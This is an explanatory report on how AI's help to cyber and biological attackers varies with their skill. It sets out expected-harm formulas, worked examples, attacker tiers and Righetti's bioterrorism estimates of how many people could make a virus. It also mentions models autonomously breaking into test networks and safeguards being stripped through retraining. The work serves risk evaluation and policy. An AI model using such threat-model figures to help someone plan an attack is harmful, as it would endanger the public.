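# How AI's help to attackers varies with their skill, and what that means for expected harm

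## Why one figure for AI uplift is not enough

AI systems that write software and explain laboratory methods can also help people who want to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Researchers call the gain such people get from AI "uplift", and companies, governments and universities now try to measure it when a new model comes out. One figure per model is not enough, because the same model can give a beginner a large gain and a specialist a small one. Which gain matters more depends on how many beginners and specialists there are, how many of each would attack, and how much damage they would do.

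*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a two-year forecast published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in January 2024, sorted attackers into three tiers by skill. For phishing and similar ways of tricking people out of their passwords, it predicted the largest gain for the least skilled, who started from a low base. For malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it predicted a moderate gain for the least skilled and very little for organised crime groups and mid-ranking states. The most capable states had a "realistic possibility" of gaining, because they might hold enough malware to train a model on. The forecast also predicted that AI would not help novices move through a network once they were inside. AI has improved so much since then that the individual predictions are out of date, but an average of them would not have described any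 of the three tiers. A later NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, still distinguished between attackers by capability. It predicted that only highly capable states would get the full benefit in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt models that anyone can buy or download.

### Uplift, skill and intent

Uplift is the change in an attacker's chance of success, speed or damage that comes from access to AI, compared with the same attacker using other available tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses as its baseline the documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already get. Amazon's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Evaluators have to choose whether to include last year's AI models in the baseline, and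 that choice can change the result a great deal, since a new model may add little to an older one that had already added a lot. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, complains that evaluators who start from different assumptions about the attacker are in effect using different baselines.

Baseline skill is what an attacker can do without the AI in question. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates why it matters by comparing a harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Each attacker arrives with part of a ladder, made of expertise, money, equipment, staff or access, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. The attack becomes feasible if the new rungs reach the gate. Otherwise, the attacker has learned something but still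 cannot carry it out. Someone who could already reach the gate gains speed or scale from AI. When a model can carry out most of an operation by itself, as is increasingly the case in hacking, the user's own skills and resources matter less.

A skill group is a set of people an analyst treats as having the same baseline skill, such as amateur hackers or holders of a relevant doctorate. The skill distribution is the number of people at each skill level. Roughly, a novice has no training in the relevant field and an expert has advanced training and practice in it, though researchers use different cutoffs for both.

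Even with the groups fixed, analysts can state a gain as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 11% and an expert's from 50% to 60%. Both gain 10 percentage points, but the novice's chance is multiplied by 11 and the expert's by 1.2. From the same data, one analyst could report that AI mainly helps novices and another that it helps both groups equally.

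Neither figure shows which gain is worse for the world. That depends on expected harm, which is the likelihood of a successful attack times the damage it would do, added up over all attackers. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts attack, the model adds 100 successful attacks by novices and one by an expert. If the expert's attack does as much damage as 200 of the novices' attacks, the model adds twice as much harm through the expert as through the novices.

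Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that much of the research on AI and hacking skips this calculation. Researchers test a model on a set of hacking tasks and present its score as evidence of risk. The score identifies a hazard and partly indicates how often attackers would use the model, but it doesn't measure whether they have any reason to adopt it or what they would achieve with it. For example, writing the email is a small part of a phishing operation, so a model that writes better emails may not lead to many more victims.

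The least familiar term in the sum is the intent rate, the share of a skill group that tries to carry out a given attack in a year. For the most destructive attacks it must be tiny. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The security writer Bruce Schneier suggests a reason in Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but their years of training also give them a professional conscience. AI gives people the ability without that training. If Schneier is right, people who become capable through AI will attack at a higher rate than people who became capable through study.

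That is plausible, but Schneier offers no data for it, and at least one modeller assumes the opposite. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) gives biologists with laboratory doctorates a higher intent rate than people with less education. AI may also change the rate itself. If laboratory work looks easier, more people may try it, whether or not it has become easier.

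### Widening the pool and raising the ceiling

AI can increase expected harm in two different ways. It can enable more people to carry out attacks that some people could already carry out, or it can enable the most skilled attackers to do more damage than anyone could before.

The pool of potential attackers was widening long before AI. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security treats this as partly bravado, but any such attack did require real skill at the time. Then came the "script kiddies", who understood little about computers and ran attack tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and AI now takes that process much further. AI raises the ceiling when an already capable group uses it to find and exploit unknown software flaws faster,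 and in greater numbers, than any team of human experts could. Lukošiūtė and Swanda call the wider pool "broadened attacker base" and the raised ceiling "novelty".

The distinction as applied to AI goes back to a paper on biology, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Sandbrink compared large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with what he named biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to design proteins and eventually perhaps whole organisms. A language model gathers scattered knowledge, explains it at the reader's level and helps when an experiment fails. It can pass on the undocumented tweaks that make a protocol work, but not the manual skills of lab work. Sandbrink therefore argued that language models mostly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while design tools mostly increase the harm that the most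 capable could do. Biologists have suggested that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how deadly they are, and a good enough design tool might let a sophisticated group overcome it.

Sandbrink set this out as four cases. With neither technology, few people can cause large-scale biological harm. Language models alone bring existing capabilities to more people, and design tools alone raise the limit for the few. With both, many people can reach the higher limit, which was the case that worried him most. This sorting of tools is provisional. Sandbrink expected that language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools, and that design tools might also lower barriers once their designs worked without laboratory testing. He called many of the risks speculative at the time. The distinction has held up better between effects than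 between products. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 specialists, restates it as risk from "diffusion" and risk from "amplification".

The two effects change different parts of the expected harm calculation. A wider pool means more people are capable of an attack, though most of them will never attempt one, and the worst possible attack stays as bad as it was. A higher ceiling increases the damage per successful attack, but only for a handful of groups. Even entirely reassuring results from a study of one effect are therefore no guide to the other.

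### How researchers grade attackers

For cyberattacks a common yardstick is a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Sella Nevo and colleagues drew it up for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024) on how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

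| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
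| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The scale grades operations, so the same people can appear at several levels. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is running an OC1 operation, and a capable group working on a low-priority target may be running an OC2 one. A count of hackers therefore doesn't directly give the number of operations at each level. The budget limit also rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so "AI lifts attackers by one level" can mean different amounts of uplift depending on the starting level.

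Each level also combines expertise with money, staff, time and access, and AI does not supply these equally. A model might give an amateur much of an OC3 team's expertise, but the amateur would still have only $1,000 and a few days. RAND acknowledges this simplification and warns that OC3 in particular groups together criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees.

In biology, analysts often sort people by education. Righetti uses three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. This is convenient because data on degrees already exist, but a degree is a poor guide to laboratory skill. Seiichi Endo, lead scientist of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, had a doctorate in virology and would sit in Righetti's top group. Yet according to Sandbrink, he failed at a laboratory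 procedure despite having the protocols, and may not have understood the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose categories Zhang adopts, handles such cases better. She defines novices as people with a general education, sub-experts as people with advanced theoretical knowledge but no experience of weapons work, and experts as people with both. In the policies that set their capability thresholds, AI companies often describe teams rather than individuals. Zhang reviewed twelve of these policies and found phrases such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" at Anthropic and "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" at Meta. Companies across the industry often leave labels like "low skilled" and "well-resourced" undefined.

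Zhang proposes grading attackers separately on six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A scale of skill alone misses important differences. A small cell of extremists may have little money and no laboratory but plenty of knowledge and patience. Unlike a lone specialist, an organisation can divide up the work and carry on after an arrest. Skill with AI is also separate from skill in the field, since a person who can retrain a model to strip out its safeguards may know no biology at all. But Zhang's grid allows 12,500 different attackers, and nobody could estimate how many real people fit each profile. The grid works for stating exactly whom a test is meant to represent. To add up harm, researchers have to use a few coarse groups and keep in mind that attackers within each group differ.

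### Where the numbers come from

The sum uses four kinds of evidence. One is population estimates, which draw on degree statistics, workforce figures and similar data to give the size of each skill group. They count people whose qualifications or jobs suggest they are capable, but don't measure how many intend harm.

Controlled trials measure uplift by splitting volunteers into a group with the AI and a group without it, setting both the same task and comparing the results. A trial can show more cleanly than any other method that AI caused a gain, but only for the sort of people who took part. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends choosing participants who fit the threat being studied, but predicts that most studies will in practice recruit college students. Including several skill levels in one trial would show more about who gains, but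 it requires a much larger sample, which may be too expensive.

Unlike a trial, records of real attacks show who chooses to attack, how skilled they are, and what they use AI for. But the records overrepresent attackers who get caught. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed had the impression that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public, so the records will understate the number of highly skilled attackers.

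Risk models combine the available evidence, and modellers estimate missing values through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges from specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how AI would change these quantities, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their estimates are judgements, and the uncertainty ranges were much wider for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage than for the chance of success, the only one of the four quantities that a controlled trial can measure directly.

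## The calculation: adding up harm across skill levels

Expected harm over a year is a sum with one line for each skill group. Take the number of people in the group, multiply by the share who try the attack, by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success does, then add up the lines:

H = Σ N(g) × i(g) × p(g) × d(g)

Here g runs over the skill groups, N(g) is the number of people in a group, i(g) its intent rate, p(g) its chance of success and d(g) the average damage per successful attack, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. Skill really varies continuously, so a purist would replace the groups with an integral over skill level s:

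H = ∫ n(s) × i(s) × p(s) × d(s) ds

where n(s) ds is the number of people whose skill lies between s and s + ds. Nobody has data that fine. The integral is mainly useful as a reminder that people inside one group differ.

Published models break the product into different factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds up harm across routes of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, and uses the yearly number of attempts on each route in place of N × i. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits that number into attackers and attempts per attacker, because AI could both draw more people into crime and let each of them work faster. The split matters much more for a ransomware gang that attacks hundreds of companies a year than for a plot that takes one person a year to prepare. Righetti's model instead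 splits the chance of success into separate factors for making a virus in a laboratory, getting past real-world obstacles such as the police and the screening of DNA orders, and the virus causing an epidemic.

Two of the quantities are easy to misread. Damage per success is an average, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. When Righetti compared studies of natural epidemics, most of them implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the range fell to 400,000 to 1.1 million once he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. The product N × i × p is an expected number of successful attacks. A value of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of a success that year, while a value of 3 means about a 95% chance of at least one success if the attacks are independent.

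Simple addition also ignores crowding and defenders' responses. Two gangs that extort the same hospital do less than twice the damage of one, and companies under heavier attack will spend more on defence. These omissions matter more when AI's effect is larger.

### Which terms AI can move

AI's contribution is the sum with AI minus the sum without it:

ΔH = Σ N(g) × [i′(g) × p′(g) × d′(g) − i(g) × p(g) × d(g)]

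The primes mark values with AI. N has no prime because the groups are defined by baseline skill, which a new model doesn't immediately change. A novice who does an expert's work with a chatbot's help still counts as a novice, but with a higher chance of success. Also moving that person into the expert group would count the same gain twice. Over several years, N may change as people learn from AI and keep what they have learned.

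The other three terms can all change at once. In his scenario of an AI that coaches people through laboratory work, for example, Righetti raises the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates from 1% to 11% and doubles their intent rate. Within a group the ratios multiply, so doubling intent, success and damage makes the group's harm eight times as large. In their models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues call the ratio for the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the ratio for the number of attacks "volume uplift".

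Intent and success also affect each other. A better chance of success should attract more attackers, and these newcomers may be less able than those who were already trying. Anterola and colleagues therefore assume that the extra attacks AI brings against well-defended organisations, using previously unknown software flaws, succeed 1% of the time, compared with 20% for established attackers. Righetti keeps the success rate of graduates who can do the laboratory work unchanged. AI should help graduates with the practical side of an attack, but those it newly makes capable of the laboratory work are probably less gifted than the few who could manage it before, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.

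Not every model accounts for the interaction. Murray and colleagues expect the number of attackers to rise with the chance of success, but their general method doesn't measure this relationship. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises the success rate for less skilled routes of attack, but their worked figures apply the higher rate only to the extra attempts, which leaves out the gain for people who would have attacked anyway. Their general formula, which subtracts harm without AI from harm with it, would include that gain.

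### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The first column is the number of people who try an attack, so it already combines N and i. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| Group | Attackers who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Harm per success | Total harm without AI | Total harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Intermediates | 5,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
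| Experts | 100 | 60% | 70% | 100 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| All | 105,100 | | | | 7,350 | 10,500 |

Total harm rises by 43%, from 7,350 to 10,500. The number of successful attacks nearly quadruples, from 410 to 1,570. The chance of success rises tenfold for novices, doubles for intermediates and rises by a sixth for experts. Averaged over all 105,100 attackers, with each counted equally, it is multiplied by about 9.6. A newspaper could truthfully report the effect of AI using the change in total harm, in successful attacks or in the average attacker's chance of success.

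All three groups contribute similar amounts to the increase of 3,150: 900 from novices, 1,250 from intermediates and 1,000 from experts. Intermediates contribute the most, but people overlook them when arguing about novices versus experts. There are enough intermediates, and they are skilled enough, for a modest gain to matter.

So far AI has changed only the chance of success. Suppose it also increases the harm from an expert's successful attack from 100 units to 150. Expected harm from experts becomes 100 × 0.7 × 150 = 10,500, and the total becomes 14,000, or 1.9 times the original. This adds 3,500 units, more than all the higher success rates added, and it involves 100 of the 105,100 people. A trial that measured only whether participants finished the task would not detect this increase.

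How the experts' increase of 4,500 divides between better odds of success and worse damage depends on which change is counted first. If success rises first, it adds 1,000 and damage then adds 3,500. If damage rises first, it adds 3,000 and success then adds 1,500. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem in their cyber models by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's share is the same in either order. By that method, damage accounts for about 72% of the experts' increase and success for about 28%. The method works within a single group or attack scenario, but not for the total over several groups, because that total is no longer a simple product.

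### Why the headcount average misleads

The average of 9.6 is far above the true ratio of 1.43 because it weights all attackers equally, while the true ratio weights them by the harm they were already expected to do. Novices are 95% of the attackers but account for 1.4% of the original harm, while experts are 0.1% of the attackers and account for 82%. Weighting the three groups' ratios of 10, 2 and 1.17 by their shares of the original harm gives an average of exactly 1.43.

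Covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, gives the size of the error. Write r for an attacker's ratio gain and h for the harm expected from that attacker before AI. Then, when intent and damage per success stay fixed,

H′/H = mean(r) + cov(r, h) / mean(h)

In the example this is 9.61 − 8.18 = 1.43. The covariance is negative because the people with the largest proportional gains did the least harm to begin with. If gains were unrelated to prior harm, the second term would be zero and the simple average would be correct.

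Averaging percentage-point gains works better than averaging ratios, though it has limits. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how to report the effects of medical treatments, explains that the average of individual differences equals the difference between the averages, but that no such rule holds for ratios. In the example, the average gain per attacker is 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying that by 105,100 attackers gives 1,160 extra successful attacks, which is correct. Averaging the ratios gives the wrong count, because the result is 9.6 when the true ratio is 3.8.

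Harm also depends on how much damage each success does, which varies too. The average damage per success, again counting every attacker equally, is 1.28 units. Multiplying that by the 1,160 extra successes gives 1,490 units of extra harm, but the actual figure is 3,150. The covariance is positive this time, because the attackers who gain the most percentage points also do the most damage per success. A headcount average therefore overstates the growth in harm if the analyst uses ratios and understates it if the analyst uses percentage points.

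Intent is a third quantity that can vary with the other two. Suppose AI raises the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points for half of two million novices and does nothing for the other half. A trial with volunteers drawn evenly from both halves would find an average gain of 5 points. Suppose also that 100 of the two million would attack. If they are spread evenly, AI produces five extra successes. If all of them are in the half that benefits, it produces ten, and if all are in the other half, it produces none. The trial result is the same in each case. The sum should use the gain among people who would attack, weighted by the damage they would do, but most volunteers would never attack.

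Persistence is one plausible link between gain and intent. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. An average for graduates combines would-be attackers who would give up early with the few who would keep going for a year, and Righetti estimates that those few would account for 63% of the group's successes. He concludes that AI would have a large effect only if it sped up the people who give up after three to six months, because most novices are in that group.

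Even the steps of a single attack can show the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack with two steps. A hundred of them are talented and have a 90% chance of success at each step, and the rest have a 1% chance. The average success rate is 9.9% per step, and multiplying the two averages gives about ten successful attacks. The actual number is 81, because the people who get through the first step are nearly all talented and usually get through the second. An analyst who measures each step on a fresh sample of novices and multiplies the results will therefore underestimate how often novices complete the whole attack. Righetti's reviewers raised this objection to an earlier draft, and he responded by estimating the chance of practical success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory.

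### Ratios, percentage points and odds

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to report a treatment's effect as a ratio or a difference. Colnet and colleagues use the example of a drug for high blood pressure that multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.6, lowering it from 20% to 12% for patients at moderate risk and from 1.5% to 0.9% for patients at mild risk. Doctors would have to treat 13 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, and 167 in the second. The drug's effect is the same in both groups when measured as a ratio, but about 13 times larger in the first group when measured as a difference. Studies cited in the paper found that doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on which measure they saw.

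With AI the baselines are much further apart, so the disagreement can be worse. Suppose that AI adds the same amount of ability to everyone. A common way to model this uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 95% chance is odds of 19. If each extra unit of skill multiplies a person's odds by a constant, then a fixed boost in skill multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Take a factor of about 7.4:

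| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio gain | Percentage-point gain | Failure rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 7 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 38 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 99% | 1.05 | 4 | 7.1 |

All three people received the same help. The novice gained most by ratio, and the person in the middle gained most in percentage points. The percentage-point gain is largest for someone who starts at 27% and ends at 73%. If we count failures instead of successes, the expert gained most, because the expert now fails a seventh as often. So a finding that "AI helps novices most" may result from measuring gains as ratios, even if the AI is no better at helping novices.

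To add up harm, it is better to use the percentage-point gain in success than the change in odds, because the gain directly gives the extra successes per attacker. The change in a mixed group's odds can also differ from the change in each member's odds. If a trial had equal numbers of people like these three, average success would rise from 49% to 65%. That would multiply the group's odds by only 1.9, even though each participant's odds would be multiplied by 7.4.

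Novices can also show very large relative gains because an attack may have many steps that must all succeed. If an attack has ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the novice succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising the chance to 60% per step increases that to about six in a thousand, a sixfold gain from a fairly modest improvement. An expert who improves from 95% to 97% per step goes from a 60% chance of overall success to 74%. That is only a 1.2-fold gain, but it adds 14 percentage points, compared with about half a point for the novice.

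AI might also help by sometimes solving the whole problem for the attacker. Colnet and colleagues discuss a similar model based on Russian roulette, in which a harmful exposure gives everyone the same additional chance of dying, on top of their other risks. People who would have died anyway are unaffected, so the survival rate falls by the same proportion in every group. Similarly, suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of solving the problem for anyone who would otherwise have failed. A 1% chance of success then becomes about 11%, a 50% chance becomes 55%, and a 95% chance becomes 95.5%. Now the novice gains most in percentage points as well. The pattern of gains across skill levels is therefore a clue to whether the AI is making each person somewhat better or sometimes doing the job itself.

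The choice of measure matters most when analysts apply a trial's result to real attackers. Suppose a trial on an easy task finds that AI raises success from 20% to 38%, and analysts want to predict its effect on people whose chance at a harder, real attack is 0.1%. If the gain of 18 percentage points carries over, their chance rises to 18.1%. If the ratio of 1.9 carries over, it rises to 0.19%. These predictions differ by a factor of 95, and the trial doesn't show which is right. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports its results in percentage points. On its easiest attack, novices gained 18 points and more skilled participants gained 5, though its estimates were generally not statistically significant. Those figures describe that task, and without the underlying success rates they are consistent with almost any pattern of ratios.

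### Skill as a threshold

For some attacks, success seems to depend less on chance than on having enough skill, as in the CSIS comparison with a gate, and AI in effect lowers the skill required. Harm is then the number of people with enough skill, times their intent rate, times the damage. How much harm AI adds depends on how many people would otherwise fall just short of the required skill.

If skill follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height, the number of people falls very quickly towards the top. The usual unit of spread is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Out of ten million people, about 317 are more than four standard deviations above the average, and about 13,500 are more than three above it. Lowering the required skill from four standard deviations above the average to three therefore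 means about 43 times as many people have enough skill. Lowering it from two to one raises the number from 227,500 to nearly 1.6 million, only about seven times as many.

The same amount of help therefore has its largest proportional effect on the hardest attacks, which almost nobody could carry out before. But it adds far more people who can carry out the easy attack, over 1.3 million compared with about 13,200 for the hard one. If the hard attack does a thousand times as much damage as the easy one and the intent rates are equal, it still accounts for nearly all of the added harm.

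These multiples depend on the shape of the tail. Some quantities, such as wealth and the size of cities, have tails closer to a power law, in which the number of people above a level falls by a fixed factor each time the level doubles. Lowering the bar by a given proportion then enlarges the pool by the same factor wherever the bar started. If the fixed factor is four, halving the bar makes the pool four times as large, whether the bar was at 10 or at 1,000. Lowering the bar by a fixed amount has less effect the higher it starts. Going from 10 to 9 enlarges the pool by 23%, while going from 1,000 to 999 enlarges it by 0.2%.

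It is unknown which distribution fits attackers' skill, partly because skill has no natural unit. An analyst can rescale it so that the same people follow a bell curve or a power law. Saying that AI is "worth one standard deviation" is only meaningful once the scale is tied to real tasks. It is more useful to know how many people can do a particular task today and how many could do it with the model. An estimate of the first number gives little information about the second, which also depends on the skill of people who can't yet do the task.

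Trials can miss this effect. When the bar is sharp, the only people who gain are those below it but not far below. A trial of undergraduates might find no uplift because they are all too far down, and a trial of professors might find none because they could already do the task, even though the pool of capable attackers has grown 43-fold. Luck and persistence blur real bars, but null results at both ends of the scale still don't rule out a large gain in the middle.

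### When novices' gains outweigh experts'

The formula turns the dispute between novices and experts into a comparison of two products. Suppose for the moment that AI changes only the chance of success, and write Δp for the percentage-point gain. Novices add more harm than experts when

N(nov) × i(nov) × Δp(nov) × d(nov) > N(exp) × i(exp) × Δp(exp) × d(exp)

Novices matter more if the number of novice attackers per expert, multiplied by the novices' gain as a fraction of the experts' gain, is larger than the ratio of an expert attack's damage to a novice attack's. In the invented example, there are 1,000 novices for each expert, and the novices' gain of 0.9 points is 0.09 of the experts' gain of 10 points. The product is 90, and an expert's attack does 100 times the damage of a novice's, so experts matter slightly more. The two groups would matter equally if novices reached 1.1% instead of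 1%, or if there were 90 experts instead of 100.

The two sides are so close that the answer is unknown, because nobody knows the number of would-be attackers, or the damage they would do, to within 10%. For some attacks, estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

The number of people at each skill level is only one factor in the product, though most people who worry chiefly about novices start from it. In Righetti's estimates, graduates in science and engineering outnumber laboratory biologists with doctorates by about 100 to 1. Among those who could make a virus without AI, he puts the ratio at only about 5 to 1, though the figures in his table come out nearer to 8 to 1. The biologists' higher success rate cancels most of the graduates' advantage in numbers, even before accounting for intent. Because a smaller share of graduates can succeed without AI, the number who can has far more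 room to grow if AI raises their success rate.

Experts generally have less room to improve than novices, because a chance of success can't exceed 100%. The experts in the example start at 60%, so even a perfect AI could add only 40 more successes among them, or 4,000 units of harm. The harm added through novices would pass that figure once their success rate reached 4.1%. If AI adds harm only by raising the chance of success, a good enough model will add more through novices than through experts, as long as enough novices are willing to try.

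This changes if AI also raises the damage experts do per success, which has no such limit. The condition must then compare changes in p × d, the expected harm per attempt, instead of changes in p alone. With damage of 150 units per success and a 70% success rate, the experts add 4,500 units of expected harm, and novices would need a 4.6% success rate to match them. If AI keeps raising the damage experts can do, the success rate novices need will keep rising too. Whether it does depends on the particular technology and can't be determined from this arithmetic.

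### When the AI does the whole task

At the far end, the AI carries out the attack and the user only asks for it. Every user then has the same chance of success and does the same damage, and the formula shrinks to

H = p(AI) × d(AI) × Σ N(g) × i(g)

Skill no longer affects the calculation. Because success and damage don't vary, the covariance terms are zero, and counting willing attackers now gives the right answer. The remaining factors are how many people want to attack and how many of them can get access to the model.

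The approach to this limit can be abrupt. In the invented example, with experts' damage back at 100, suppose an AI becomes able to carry out, for anyone who asks, an attack with a 10% chance of success and 5 units of harm. Intermediates can already do at least this well with AI help, so they and the experts gain nothing. But each of the 100,000 novices now does 0.5 units of expected harm instead of 0.01. Total harm rises from 10,500 to 59,500, and novices are responsible for 84% of it. An evaluation that tested only whether the AI could match an expert would find that it couldn't, and would miss this increase.

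In computer attacks, the limit is no longer hypothetical. By spring 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, two models had each completed a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network by themselves in some test runs. But Schneier on Security notes that today's systems, which can carry out attacks automatically, all do better when skilled attackers use them. A skilled user may pick a better target, notice when the model has gone wrong, or know how to turn a break-in into money. As long as skill helps, the full formula applies, with a smaller gap between the groups' chances of success.

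Full automation also weakens the link between the number of attacks and the number of attackers. The sum assumes that the number of attempts depends on how many people are willing to make them and how many each can make in a year. Anterola and colleagues point out that one person running automated attacks at machine speed could launch orders of magnitude more attempts than that assumption allows, and that the number of attacks might come to depend on what AI can do instead of how many attackers there are. Their estimates leave this out, so they are conservative about the number of attacks. With full automation, one willing person with enough computing power and money could matter more than 100,000 novices making one attempt each, and the number of vulnerable targets and the speed at which defenders could repair them would limit the harm.

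## Estimating how many people have which skills

Researchers can't survey attackers about their skills, so they start with people they can count, such as graduates or known criminal groups. They then estimate what share of those people could carry out a given attack and what share would want to. They base these estimates on databases of past plots, surveys of specialists, and reference classes, which are sets of loosely similar events whose frequency is better known. For example, nobody knows how often people try to start epidemics, so researchers might look at the public list of attempts to assassinate US presidents.

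Righetti's model of bioterrorism is one of the most detailed public examples. It covers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. Righetti gives a number and a range for each step, so readers can see which steps rest on data and which on judgement.

### Counting people by education

Righetti starts with the US, which has good degree statistics, and then scales up to the world. American universities award about 10,500 doctorates a year in biology and bioengineering, and he counts roughly a quarter of them, 2,600, as providing relevant laboratory training. He treats the roughly 45 yearly cohorts of working-age graduates as equivalent to 16 recent ones, because universities awarded far fewer of these degrees in the late 1970s and older graduates may have lost their skills or never learned current techniques. He then keeps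 the roughly 60% who could afford the equipment, with cost estimates ranging from $10,000 to $100,000.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people a year, US | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Equivalent number of yearly cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total as a multiple of the US total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
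| Product | about 87,000 | about 23 million | about 190 million |
| Righetti's final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| 90% range | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

The multiplier of 3.5 for the rest of the world is fairly well supported. The world has 25 times the population of the US, but a much smaller share of people elsewhere have both the education and the money. The world economy is 6.6 times the size of the American one, and the US awards about a third of the world's virology doctorates, which would imply a multiplier of three. The 3.5 figure is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

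The final figure for biologists is harder to check because Righetti raised it to 150,000 after comparing his result with private sources, including unpublished work by a biosecurity consultancy that used other data, such as counts of journal articles. Which doctorates to count is also partly subjective. Under an older official classification of degrees, the relevant share is 37% instead of 25%.

Righetti mentions wealth and "agenticness", roughly the ability to get things done, as alternatives to sorting people by education. Nobody publishes statistics on agenticness, though it may matter more than a degree.

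### From degrees to laboratory skill

The head counts are the firm part of the model. Righetti's other estimates, with their 90% ranges, are much looser:

| Group | Could make the virus in a laboratory | Of those, would get past practical obstacles | Would try, per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20% (5–50%) | 65% (40–100%) | 0.3 (0.03–3) |
| Science and engineering bachelors | 1% (0.1–4%) | 26% (10–70%) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) |
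| Everyone else | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | 26% (10–70%) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

Graduates outnumber biologists by 100 to 1, but a biologist is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, so capable graduates outnumber capable biologists by only about 5 to 1. The gap narrows even more for people with neither qualification, who outnumber biologists by more than 1,300 to 1 overall but by only about 3 to 1 among those who could do the laboratory work.

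So the result depends heavily on the factor of 20, and Righetti's sources disagree about it. In a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, 12 experts put novices' chances at 0–5% and those of highly skilled individuals at 55–75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. From the experts' median answers, Righetti derives success rates of about 11% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates. He also tried a rough check based on error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, and got 13% and 0.02%.

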